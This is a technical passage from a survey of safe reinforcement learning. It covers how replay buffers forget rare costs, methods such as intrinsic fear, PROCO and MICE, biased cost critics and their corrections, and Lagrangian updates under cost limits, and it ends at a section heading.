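An agent that learns to avoid an accident stops producing examples of it. Suppose the first round of 10,000 transitions contains 100 with a cost and later rounds of the same size contain none. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the stored transitions have a cost, and after 100 rounds, 0.01% do. About 97% of batches of 256 drawn uniformly from the data would then contain no transitions with a cost. If the buffer also drops its oldest entries, it eventually loses all 100 examples.

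Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used a toy problem to show that a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to predict the value of each action, can forget how to avoid danger. A player moves left or right on a hill that slopes up to the right, earns more reward for standing higher, and dies by stepping off either edge. The DQN soon learned to stop short of the right-hand edge, but with further training it began always moving right, and the player died again. The same network weights determine the values of all states, so updates on safe states can change the values near the edge when the training data includes few examples from there. Lipton and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the agent samples uniformly from its entire past.

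Intrinsic fear trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. The method stores the k states before each catastrophe in a danger buffer and states further from any catastrophe in a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear network takes half its states from each buffer. The agent multiplies the predicted danger by a constant called the fear factor and subtracts the result from its learning target for each action.

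In the hill problem, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. The choice of k mattered in a pole-balancing task, where k = 5 worked in some runs, but in others the network predicted danger only when it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues switched to k = 20. They also tried simply sampling catastrophes more often when training the DQN, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. Training on the catastrophes more often was apparently not enough without a warning about the states leading up to them.

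Results on three Atari games were less uniform. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all of them, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suspect that it found a region where accepting more deaths led to more points. They also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear network is perfect, the method lowers average reward by at most the fear factor times the probability that the best policy enters the danger zone.

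Training on batches that are half dangerous states and half safe ones distorts the predicted probabilities. If 0.1% of all states are dangerous, the network overstates the odds of danger by a factor of about 1,000. An output of 50% then corresponds to a true risk of 0.1%, and an output of 90% to about 0.9%. This may be harmless if the prediction is used in a penalty whose size the designer tunes anyway, but it would be a serious error if the prediction were compared with a cost limit.

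Later methods kept the separate buffers. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) used them because an ordinary replay buffer soon lost its few unsafe samples. Ju and colleagues fill a fixed share of each batch from an unsafe buffer so that their safety critic keeps training on old failures as new ones become rare. The MICE method of Gao and colleagues also stores unsafe states and uses them to correct underestimated costs.

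Safety labels in old data can become outdated, however. A recorded transition stays correct when the policy changes, but a label such as "a fall followed within 20 steps" depends on what the policy did during those steps. A skilled policy might recover from a stumble that made an earlier one fall. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict the number of steps before an unsafe state and, when used with on-policy algorithms, discards samples from older policies for this reason. Ju and colleagues keep the old failures but give less weight to states longer before the fall, where the label is less certain. Keeping old labels can make the agent too cautious, but without them it may forget the danger.

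### Learning from violations that did not happen

If data collection is safe from the start, the stored data may contain no violations. Xue and colleagues studied this case with fixed datasets from which they had removed all unsafe transitions. Some of the remaining states were safe themselves but led inevitably to a violation a few steps later. A cost critic trained only on zero costs cannot identify these states.

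Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in five steps:

1. It trains several neural networks on the safe data to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. A large language model receives a description of the task and its safety rule, and writes a cost function that is stricter than the rule.
3. PROCO tests this function on at most 100 real unsafe transitions, all of which it must flag, and on the safe data, of which it should flag only a moderate share. If it fails, the language model gets the results and tries again.
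4. Starting from real states, PROCO simulates short sequences of actions with some random noise and keeps only the sequences that end up breaking the stricter rule.
5. It trains the cost critic on both real and simulated data, but the reward critic and the policy only on real data.

The cost critic predicts the worst future violation instead of the total cost, because Xue and colleagues want no violations. Stricter costs help because the simulation reaches a state that counts as unsafe in fewer steps, which leaves less time for prediction errors to build up. Longer simulations made the policies less safe in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

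Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing offline methods and tested them on 17 simulated tasks. The best combination met the safety threshold on 15 tasks, while the same method without PROCO met it on none. Adding PROCO cut that method's average scaled cost from 10.7 to 0.6, below the threshold of 1, but also cut its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. When the full set of unsafe data was available, PROCO still reduced violations but lowered reward, so its advantage was clearest when the data contained few violations.

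The method works only if someone can describe the danger in terms of the recorded state. A language model can write a rule about distance from an obstacle if the state includes that distance, but not about a hazard that no sensor measures. Policies were also less safe with DeepSeek R1 than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a growing-batch loop, each new deployment could test the simulated dangers against reality, but the experiments did not include that step.

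### How many updates per transition

The update-to-data ratio, or replay ratio, is the number of gradient updates per new transition. A growing-batch learner that makes 200,000 updates after a round of 10,000 transitions has a ratio of 20. With batches of 256, it uses each transition an average of 5,120 times.

Making more updates on the same data improves the policy, up to a point. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, trained SAC on simulated control tasks at several ratios of updates to environment steps. After 500,000 steps, the average return was 191 at a ratio of 1, 255 at 4, 294 at 8 and 162 at 32. After 300,000 steps, a ratio of 8 was still behind a ratio of 1, so the best ratio depended on when they measured the return.

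High ratios can cause three problems. The network can overfit the small dataset of the first rounds. The critic's values can diverge, because an overestimate raises the target, which raises the next estimate. A high ratio allows many such cycles before new data can correct the error. The network can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. Researchers have linked plasticity loss to inactive units, growing weights and less varied internal representations, but Maheshwari and colleagues note that none of these explains it in every setting.

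In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated value divergence from inactive units in more than 600 training runs. They used unusually wide critics without normalisation and stopped a run when its critic's loss or values exploded. On a simulated running task at a ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the critic's units were inactive, yet the agent kept improving and no run exploded. On a walking task, 31 of 64 runs at a ratio of 4 exploded within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in random seed.

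Growth in the critic's values over the first 15,000 steps predicted which walking runs would explode with an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a four-legged task, the AUC was 0.98. The share of inactive units did not predict explosions in either task. Networks of ordinary width did not explode on the walking task within 40,000 steps, even at a ratio of 16, so the risk of explosion depends on network size as well as on the ratio.

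Bu and colleagues studied reward critics. A cost critic is even simpler to check because its correct values have known bounds. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every prediction should lie between 0 and 100. A negative prediction must be wrong, and it makes the policy look safer than any real policy could be.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, is a common defence, and RLPD relies on it. In Bu and colleagues' walking task, 0 of 32 runs exploded with it and 17 of 32 without it. But where neither version exploded, the normalised critic ended with about a third of the unnormalised critic's return. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026), layer normalisation combined with periodic resets did worse than resets alone at every level of noise added to the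 agent's observations. In the paper's hardest settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than gradual plasticity loss, so a method that only restores plasticity may not address the main problem.

### Resetting the networks

A reset replaces some or all of a network's weights with new random values and keeps the dataset. The reset network is not biased toward early data and can train on everything collected so far. In continual learning, however, it starts acting immediately, before any retraining. This is especially harmful under a cost limit because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the agent no longer knows which states to avoid and may keep visiting them until the safety critic has relearned which ones are unsafe.

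Kim and colleagues train several agents on the same data and reset them in turn. In each state, every agent proposes an action, and the critic that has gone longest without a reset scores the proposals. The system picks proposal k with a probability proportional to exp(βQₖ / max Q), where Qₖ is the proposal's score and β controls how strongly the system favours the highest-scoring one. With β = 50, a proposal with 90% of the best score is about 150 times less likely to be picked than the best one. For safe learning, they mix these probabilities with a second set that favours low predicted cost.

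In tests on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, using a cautious version of SAC as the base method, ordinary resets slightly improved the final reward but greatly increased the training cost. A two-agent ensemble earned more reward than ordinary resets and had a much lower training cost. Its protection still depends on the old critic. If the two agents' proposed actions score within 1% of each other, the freshly reset agent acts nearly 40% of the time, even if its action is dangerous in a way the critic has not learned.

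Maheshwari and colleagues' method, AltNet, closes this gap by never letting a freshly reset network act. One network acts while the other trains on the shared data. At fixed intervals they swap roles, and AltNet resets the network that has just stopped acting. At a ratio of 1, Kim and colleagues' ensemble still had sharp drops in return after resets, and AltNet avoided them. Across four tasks and two ratios, AltNet's average return over all of training was 6% higher than the ensemble's and 38% higher than plain SAC's. These tasks had no cost limit. The network that isn't acting also learns entirely from data the other collected, so its cost estimates may be wrong for actions the other never tried.

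*Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) resets only a small part of each unit at a time. On a simulated four-legged robot with changing friction, it prevented lasting collapses in performance when the largest reset per unit was between 1% and 5%. Smaller resets restored too little plasticity, and larger ones erased useful skills.

Growing-batch learning makes resets much less dangerous, because the deployed policy keeps acting while the candidate trains. An engineer can reset the candidate's networks after every round and deploy the retrained candidate only if it passes its checks. The remaining risk is that a network trained from scratch may behave very differently from the deployed policy, even if both score equally well on the stored data.

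### When the environment changes

Reusing stored transitions assumes that an action still has the effect it had when the system recorded it. If a vehicle's brakes wear, a cost critic trained on old transitions in which the vehicle stopped in time underestimates the danger. Whether to discard such data depends on the size of the change and on whether the old conditions will return.

Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple estimate. Suppose a quantity has shifted by M, each measurement has noise with variance σ², and there are n₁ measurements from before the shift and n₂ from after it. An estimate that gives weight b to the old average and 1 − b to the new one has an expected squared error of

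b²M² + b²σ²/n₁ + (1 − b)²σ²/n₂.

A temperature sensor with σ = 1 degree has 900 readings from before a recalibration and 100 from after it. Pooling all the readings gives the average of the old ones a weight of b = 0.9, and discarding the old ones gives b = 0. The two methods are equally accurate if the recalibration shifted the readings by about 0.11 degrees, and discarding is better if the shift was larger. But at 0.11 degrees, down-weighting the old readings to b = 0.45 gives about half the mean squared error of either method.

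Their experiments with the walking robot followed the same pattern. The method learned a model of the environment and trained on either the full history or the newest 10,000 transitions:

| Change to the robot | Return, full history | Return, newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor strength permanently halved | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 |

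When the permanent change was smaller, with strength at 60%, keeping the full history was still better than discarding old data. The benefit of discarding also depended on the learning algorithm. A second algorithm gained almost nothing from discarding old data after motor damage, but doing so hurt it as clearly as it hurt the first when conditions alternated. The chillers in Luo and colleagues' buildings fouled and recovered after cleaning, which resembles the alternating case, so their old data would probably become useful again.

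To detect a change without being told, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the robot's joints responded to its motor commands in each episode and looked for jumps. In all five runs where motor strength was permanently halved, the method found the change one episode later. A rule for deciding how to respond, based on the estimated size of the change and on how well age separated outdated data from current data, chose correctly in only three of those five runs and in 19 of 24 overall. The rule also used the complete record of each run, which a live system would not have.

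Prioritised replay can make outdated data more harmful when the environment changes. Once the critic has adapted to the new conditions, older transitions have large TD errors because they no longer match the environment, so they are sampled more often. *GB-DQN* (2025) counters this by combining the TD-error priority with a weight that decays exponentially with age. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEER, which trains a classifier to tell the latest rewards from those just before them. If the classifier is accurate enough, DEER treats the environment as changed and favours old transitions whose predicted value has changed little.

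Duan and colleagues changed friction and joint damping halfway through training on a simulated running task. After the largest change, DEER averaged a return of 9,856, compared with 5,204 for ordinary prioritised replay and 8,044 for the best alternative. Without a change, all the methods performed about equally.

When an agent updates its policy continually, its rewards can shift because the policy changed or because the environment did. A growing-batch learner keeps its policy fixed during each round, so a shift within a round is better evidence that the environment changed. But worn brakes may not affect the rewards until the first collision. In safety applications, monitoring physical responses such as stopping distance is therefore worthwhile, because it can reveal the wear before a collision happens.

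## Estimating a new policy's cost from old data

A cost critic tends to predict too little cost even when its transitions are correct and up to date, because the policy and the critic are each trained using the other's outputs, which turns random errors into a consistent bias.

### How the estimate comes out too low

Suppose an agent can choose among five actions in some state, and each has a true total cost of 21, against a limit of 20. The critic's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true cost, or about 18.7. It falls below 20 about 84% of the time, so a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate usually looks safe even though every action breaks the limit.

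In symbols, if ε is an error that averages zero,

E[minₐ (Q_c(s, a) + ε)] ≤ minₐ Q_c(s, a).

A policy is trained to maximise predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, so a higher λ pushes it more strongly towards actions whose cost is underestimated. λ rises when the policy appears to exceed the cost limit, which is also when an accurate estimate matters most. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the bias mainly while a policy is violating its constraint.

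Bellman updates then carry the error back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 2.3 in one state lowers the estimate ten steps earlier by about 2.1. The policy also chooses among noisy estimates at each of those ten steps, so each step can add another shortfall.

Distribution shift increases the noise, because the critic was trained on few examples of the actions the new policy prefers. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 4, the lowest estimate averages 16.3. Uneven coverage also draws the policy towards the actions with the least data. Suppose four of the five actions are common in the data and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the fifth is rare and its error has a standard deviation of 4. The rare action has the lowest estimate about 45% of the time, although its true cost is no lower than the others'. In those cases, its estimate averages about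 17.5.

When the critic underestimates an action's cost, new data can correct the error once the deployed policy acts on the estimate. An overestimate can persist because the policy avoids the action. Gao and colleagues point out that this avoidance also limits how far overestimates spread through the Bellman updates.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues found the severe underestimates in SAC-Lagrangian, the cost-limited version of SAC. During training on two example tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the average with the critic's prediction.

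### Adding a margin for disagreement

One correction trains several cost critics and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues use E networks that differ only in their initial weights, train them all on the same data, and replace the single estimate with an upper bound:

Q_upper(s, a) = mean of the E estimates + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose four critics predict costs of 17, 18, 19 and 22 for a policy, and the limit is 20. The predictions have a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 1.87. The policy counts as safe with k = 0.5, which gives a bound of 19.9, but not with k = 1, which gives 20.9.

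Wu and colleagues used four critics for simulated walking and running and six for navigation, with k = 0.5 in all but one task. When they set k to zero, violations rose significantly, and in two navigation tasks training never reached a policy that met the limit. Larger values generally lowered the cost but eventually limited the reward. Adding critics also tended to lower the cost, though the benefit was small except in a harder task where a simulated car had to reach buttons.

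The margin can exclude policies that meet the cost limit. A policy with a true cost of 18 is acceptable under a limit of 20, but if the critics average 18 with a standard deviation of 3, then k = 1 raises the estimate to 21 and rules the policy out. In principle the margin shrinks as data accumulate, because critics that see more of the policy's own behaviour should disagree less. Wu and colleagues observed such a decline in their full algorithm, CAL, which also stabilises the policy updates.

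A simpler version takes the highest of several cost estimates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the maximum of four cost critics to decide which actions to block, and describes this as a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) also uses pessimistic cost estimates, pretraining its cost critic on a fixed dataset with no new data arriving.

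Taking a maximum helps only to the extent that the critics' errors differ. In the five-action example, suppose two critics with independent errors score each action and the agent uses the higher score. The lowest of the five resulting estimates averages about 20.2, which is still too low but no longer under the limit. If the two critics make identical errors, the average stays at 18.7. In Gao and colleagues' tests on two navigation tasks, taking the maximum of two critics reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the networks.

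### Limiting the cost of the worst episodes

Tail-risk critics estimate the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes, instead of the average cost over all outcomes. The cost limit then applies to the CVaR, so α = 0.1 limits the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes. Setting α = 1 recovers the limit on the ordinary average.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced such a critic for soft actor-critic. They motivated it with a two-step problem in which each move earns a reward of 1 and costs 1, and the limit is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8 and complies, yet 81% of its episodes cost 2. Their critic has one network for the mean cost Q_c and another for the variance V_c. If costs follow a normal distribution,

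CVaR_α = Q_c + [φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α] √V_c,

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor in brackets is about 1.75 for α = 0.1 and 0.80 for α = 0.5. A policy with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 4 then has a tail cost of 22.0 or 18.2, so it fails a limit of 20 at the stricter setting and passes at the looser one.

The normal distribution poorly describes rare, severe accidents. Suppose 1% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the formula gives an average cost of 27.5 for the worst 1% of episodes, when the true average is 100. For the worst 10%, it gives 18.5, when the true average is 10. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, added a version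 that learns the quantiles of the cost, the values below which given shares of outcomes fall. This version was more conservative and did better where costs did not follow a normal distribution.

The variance in the tail-risk critic's formula measures how much the cost varies from one episode to the next, which can be large even with unlimited data, whereas disagreement within an ensemble reflects uncertainty in the critics' estimates. A tail-risk critic can therefore underestimate the tail when data are scarce, although its margin may happen to cover the error. Wu and colleagues also found the learned variance less stable in training than an ensemble's variance, and suggest this as one reason WCSAC did worse than CAL.

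More data can shrink an ensemble's margin, but they do not lessen the environment's own randomness. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that risk aversion reduces the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, by an amount that depends on this randomness and on the chosen risk level.

Researchers are still developing tail-risk critics. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) learns the cost distribution by quantiles and adjusts λ using the tail of the costs in actual episodes. An error in the critic therefore doesn't directly affect λ, although it still distorts the policy's training. The method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 benchmark tasks, and in tasks with a speed limit it cut costs by 19–63% compared with earlier methods. However, measuring the tail takes many episodes, because at α = 0.1 only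 ten in every hundred fall in it.

### Dropping the lowest quantiles

Li and colleagues adapt truncated quantile critics, which other researchers developed in 2020 to stop reward critics from overestimating. Each of N critics predicts M quantiles of the total cost. The method pools the N × M values, sorts them, drops the lowest k_c, and uses the rest for the training target:

target = c + γ × (the remaining quantiles for the next state and action).

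If the pooled quantiles are 2, 10, 14, 16, 18 and 24, their mean is 14, and dropping the lowest raises it to 16.4. The designer can adjust the correction in small steps. For example, in simulated walking with a speed limit, Li and colleagues used five critics with 25 quantiles each and set k_c to 5. Pooling also makes training steadier because every critic learns from the same large set of values.

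Truncation drops low cost values whether they are low by mistake or because some episodes really do have low costs. Even a perfect critic would therefore overestimate the cost, and Bellman updates would carry that error backwards too. The method also works less well when costs are rare. Li and colleagues found that dropping too many values could suppress learning in navigation tasks, where both costs and large rewards are sparse. They used no truncation in those tasks and did not truncate cost values in simulated driving.

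The navigation experiments kept the pooled quantiles but trained the policy and λ on an upper bound for the tail cost. The critic's bias still converged to zero in every task, while the comparison methods were either too cautious or unstable. This result supports pooling quantiles, but not truncation.

### Adding cost near remembered danger

The corrections so far apply the same rule in every state. MICE, the method of Gao and colleagues, instead raises the estimate near places where costs have occurred. It stores states with a positive cost in a memory and compresses each one with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between states. For each new state it finds the ten nearest entries and computes an added cost:

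c_I = √(Σ ξ / (l² + ξ)),

where l is the distance to an entry, ξ is 0.001, and the sum runs over the ten entries. If all ten match the current state exactly, c_I is √10, or about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1, before the method normalises the values. The cost critic's target becomes

c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′).

The weight β keeps the addition from growing into a large overestimate. After the nth update, with b as the critic's estimated bias and α again as the step size,

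β ← max{γⁿ(β − αb / c_I), 0}.

When the bias b is negative, the critic underestimates the cost, so β increases before the factor γⁿ shrinks it. With α = 0.1, b = −2 and c_I = 0.5, the increase is 0.4. Calculating b requires the true cost, which is unknown, so MICE uses the discounted cost of episodes that the current policy has just completed. The added cost fades over time because of γⁿ, and Gao and colleagues rely on this to prove that the critic converges to the true optimal cost. The proof assumes a finite problem, a separate table entry for each state and action, and a learner that tries every pair infinitely often, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

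Gao and colleagues added MICE to CPO and PID Lagrangian and tested it on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit. They trained for 10 million steps on each task, with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The bias, measured against the average of 1,000 episodes, moved close to zero over training. In the tasks with a speed limit, MICE stayed within the constraint throughout training. In the navigation tasks, it reduced violations, with rewards similar to or higher than those of the comparison methods.

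One of their experiments shows that the location of the added cost matters. When they replaced c_I with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. A constant raises the estimate everywhere, so it doesn't steer the policy toward one route over another.

They also prove a bound on the next policy's cost:

d − I + √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here I is the total discounted added cost, φ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε is the largest average change in predicted cost that the new policy's choices cause in any state. The added cost lowers the bound by I compared with ordinary CPO. But with the experiments' settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.1, the bound allows a cost of up to 140 above d − I, which is far too loose to guarantee that a policy stays under a limit of 25.

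MICE needs extra computation because it compares every training state with the memory. Using more neighbours improved safety but took longer. The added cost depends only on the state, so braking and accelerating beside a wall receive the same added cost, and the critic can distinguish them only by the states they lead to.

A growing-batch learner would also have to change how MICE uses its memory. The original method stores only unsafe states from the latest policy and limits each policy change so that those states remain relevant. Li and colleagues think the idea could work with off-policy methods. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from an existing dataset when collecting unsafe experience is impractical, and reweighting the data to correct for the difference between policies. When cost labels are noisy, they suggest storing states based on their expected total cost instead of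 a single label.

### When the corrections fail

*CARE-VI* (2026), which studies critics in off-policy learning, separates their errors into bias, which comes from limited data and imperfect networks, and random fluctuation from training. Disagreement within an ensemble reflects the fluctuation but can miss a bias that all the critics share. Suppose four critics predict 17.9, 18.0, 18.1 and 18.2 for an action with a true cost of 21. Their standard deviation is only 0.11, so adding two standard deviations to their mean (k = 2) raises the estimate to only about 18.3.

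Critics that learn from the same transitions are likely to share some mistakes. For example, if a dataset stores the actions a policy proposed instead of the ones a safety filter carried out, every critic learns the same error. Pooling the critics' quantiles can make their estimates even more alike. Li and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, because the critics receive highly correlated gradients and their estimates may not differ for unfamiliar actions. They suggest starting each critic from a different fixed random function, or using other techniques that keep critics diverse. *CARE-VI* instead calibrates the error bound for each candidate action before ranking the actions. Calibration requires some evidence of the critics' real errors, which is hardest to get for untried actions.

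Rare costs cause a similar failure early in training. If the critics have seen almost no costs, they may all predict nearly zero. With predictions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 and a true cost of 12, k would have to be about 170 for the bound to reach the true cost. Wu and colleagues' upper bound initially overestimated costs in a simulated hopping task, but not in a navigation task with sparse costs. Li and colleagues also found early underestimates in navigation, along with violations in both training and evaluation. They concluded that biased cost estimates limited safety in those tasks more than the agent's way of exploring did, and proposed prioritised replay as a possible remedy. MICE cannot help until an unsafe state has entered its memory.

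Pessimism can also be too strong. Wu and colleagues trained CAL with 20 updates per environment step in most tasks. Li and colleagues used one update per step in their comparison, because the higher ratio quickly made the policy too cautious when each step's cost was either 0 or 1. They note that the original speed-limit experiments used a more informative cost, the robot's actual speed. A value of k that suits one cost signal and update ratio may therefore be wrong for another.

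Strong pessimism can also be self-perpetuating in growing-batch learning. If the critics' estimates of a useful action's cost differ widely, the margin keeps the policy away from that action, so the next batch contains no examples of it and the estimates continue to differ. A penalty on actions outside the data can have the same effect. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) combined such a penalty with a rule that sampled several actions and executed the one with the lowest predicted cost. The rule reduces risk if the critic is accurate, but it picks the lowest of several noisy estimates, as in the five-action example, so it depends on the penalty to keep those estimates from being too low.

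### Measuring the bias

Bias is the critic's prediction minus the policy's real discounted cost. To measure it during training, an engineer can:

1. Freeze the policy and the critics.
2. Run the policy for many episodes and record the critic's prediction for the first state and action of each.
3. Add up γᵗcₜ over each episode.
4. Subtract the average of these sums from the average prediction.

Both sides must use the same units. Critics predict discounted costs, while designers usually state the limit as a plain total per episode. For an episode of T steps, Li and colleagues convert the limit with

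d = d_episode × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ)).

A cost limit of 5 over 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of 0.5 when γ = 0.99. Comparing the critic's output directly with 5 would permit about ten times the intended cost. The formula assumes that cost is spread evenly over the episode, so it is less reliable when most of the cost comes near the start or the end. The critic can also appear to overestimate if an engineer stops recording after 100 steps but the critic predicts costs beyond them, because the missing steps carry 37% of the discounted weight.

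A negative bias means the critic underestimates the cost, so the policy may exceed the limit while the training record shows compliance. A positive bias means the critic overestimates the cost, so the method gives up reward for caution it may not need. When the method adds a deliberate margin, both the plain average of the critics and the upper bound are worth checking. If the average is well below the real cost but the bound is above it, the policy is relying on the margin to make up for the critics' underestimate.

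A critic's average error can be near zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. If its estimates are 3 too high in open space and 3 too low beside obstacles, and both kinds of states are equally common, the average error is zero, but the critic underestimates the danger near obstacles. Measuring the error separately for different kinds of states can reveal this. A small Bellman error doesn't rule it out, because it only shows that the critic is close to its own targets, which may be just as wrong.

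The number of episodes determines the smallest bias that the check can detect. If discounted costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 2, about as large as the 2.3 shortfall in the five-action example. With 1,000 episodes, the number Gao and colleagues used, the standard error falls to 0.6. These episodes take only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot they can cause the collisions that the limit is meant to prevent.

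Growing-batch learning supplies some of these measurements without extra episodes, because each round runs a fixed policy. An engineer can save the critic's prediction for a candidate before deployment and compare it with the cost measured in the next round. If five candidates in a row cost about 3 more than predicted, the sixth prediction is probably too low as well. The engineer can make this comparison only after the policy has acted, and the error can be larger if the policy changes more than it did in earlier rounds.

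## Updating the policy under a cost limit

A cost estimate that is too low also weakens the penalty on cost during training, because most methods set λ from the same estimate.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Let J_r(π) and J_c(π) be the expected total reward and cost of a policy π. The standard approach combines them into one function, the Lagrangian, using the multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

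If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. If a policy exceeds the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. The policy whose lowest value of L over λ is highest therefore has the highest reward of all policies that meet the limit.

Algorithms approach this solution by alternating two small steps. With λ fixed, they change the policy to raise the average of

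Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

over states from the dataset and actions from the policy in training. Then, with the policy fixed, they update

λ ← max(0, λ + α (Ĉ − d)),

where Ĉ is the estimated cost and α is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when the cost is over budget and can fall when the policy is safely under it.

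Suppose a risky action has a predicted reward of 10 and a predicted cost of 6, and a careful action has 8 and 1. If an action's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, then at λ = 0.5 they score 7 and 7.5, so the policy shifts towards the careful one. Suppose also that the cost limit is 20 and the policy's true cost is 24, but the critic's estimate is 19. With a step size of 0.01, λ should rise to 0.54, but it falls to 0.49. After ten such updates, λ is 0.40 and the two actions score the same. After one more, training favours the risky action, even though the policy has been over the limit throughout.

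The step size matters because the exact solution for λ is useless during training. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the best λ for a fixed policy is infinite if the cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. A tiny error in the cost estimate can therefore move λ from one extreme to the other. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective so that the best λ no longer jumps, and finds it with a short numerical search. If λ can be at most 100 and an accuracy of 0.01 is enough, a ternary search needs about 23 steps.

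Most methods instead change λ gradually. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that convergence proofs for the alternating updates have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. They add that many policies may therefore violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Critic estimates or measured costs

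The estimate Ĉ can come from the cost critic or from the costs of real episodes. A critic can evaluate a policy after every gradient step, even if that policy has never acted. WCSAC, the tail-risk method, uses the critic and averages its predictions over replayed states.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) tried this with simulated robots that see only camera images. The critic was so biased that the agent could not learn safe policies, and standard corrections did not solve the problem. They explain that the bias does harm in two ways, because the critic is used both to update the policy and to set λ. They attribute the bias to the camera's limited view, replayed data and one-step targets.

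They therefore kept the critic for the policy step but updated λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode. In the worked example, λ would then correctly rise to 0.54. Their method reached a safe policy in five of six navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the sixth, which used a four-legged robot, the average cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the step size for λ made that robot much safer but lowered its reward.

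Measured costs give an unbiased but noisy estimate of the expected cost of the policy that produced them. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20 and the step size is 0.01, noise from a single episode moves λ up or down by about 0.2, while an average cost 4 above the limit raises it by 0.04. Hogewind and colleagues found the procedure stable only when the step size was small enough. Averaging costs over 100 episodes reduces the noise in each update to about 0.02.

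In growing-batch learning, the cost is measured on the deployed policy, but the candidate policy moves away from it over thousands of updates without acting in the environment. If a method keeps applying the same measured excess of 4, λ rises by 0.04 at every step, from 0.5 to 4.5 after 100 steps, however cautious the candidate becomes. One compromise is to use the measurement to correct the critic. If the critic predicted a cost of 19 for the deployed policy and the measured cost was 24, the method adds 5 to the critic's predictions for the candidate. This works as long as the critic's error stays roughly constant while the policy changes.

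### Discounted and undiscounted costs

A mismatch between discounted and undiscounted costs can also distort λ. A policy with an average cost of 0.02 per step accumulates a cost of 20 over a 1,000-step episode, but a critic with γ = 0.99 should predict only about 2 at the start of the episode. If the method compares that 2 with a limit of 20, λ falls to zero.

The conversion formula from the previous section, which Liu and colleagues also used for their baselines, turns the limit of 20 into about 2. It also divides any excess over the limit by about ten, so an excess of 4 per episode becomes 0.4 and λ moves a tenth as fast at the same step size. A step size tuned on measured episode costs can therefore be far too small for critic estimates.

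Some papers use a third convention, in which d is an average cost per step. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) sets d = 0.025, a total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, and compares the predicted cost with d / (1 − γ), which is 2.5 at γ = 0.99. The same safety requirement can therefore appear in code as 25, 2.5 or 0.025.

### Why λ oscillates

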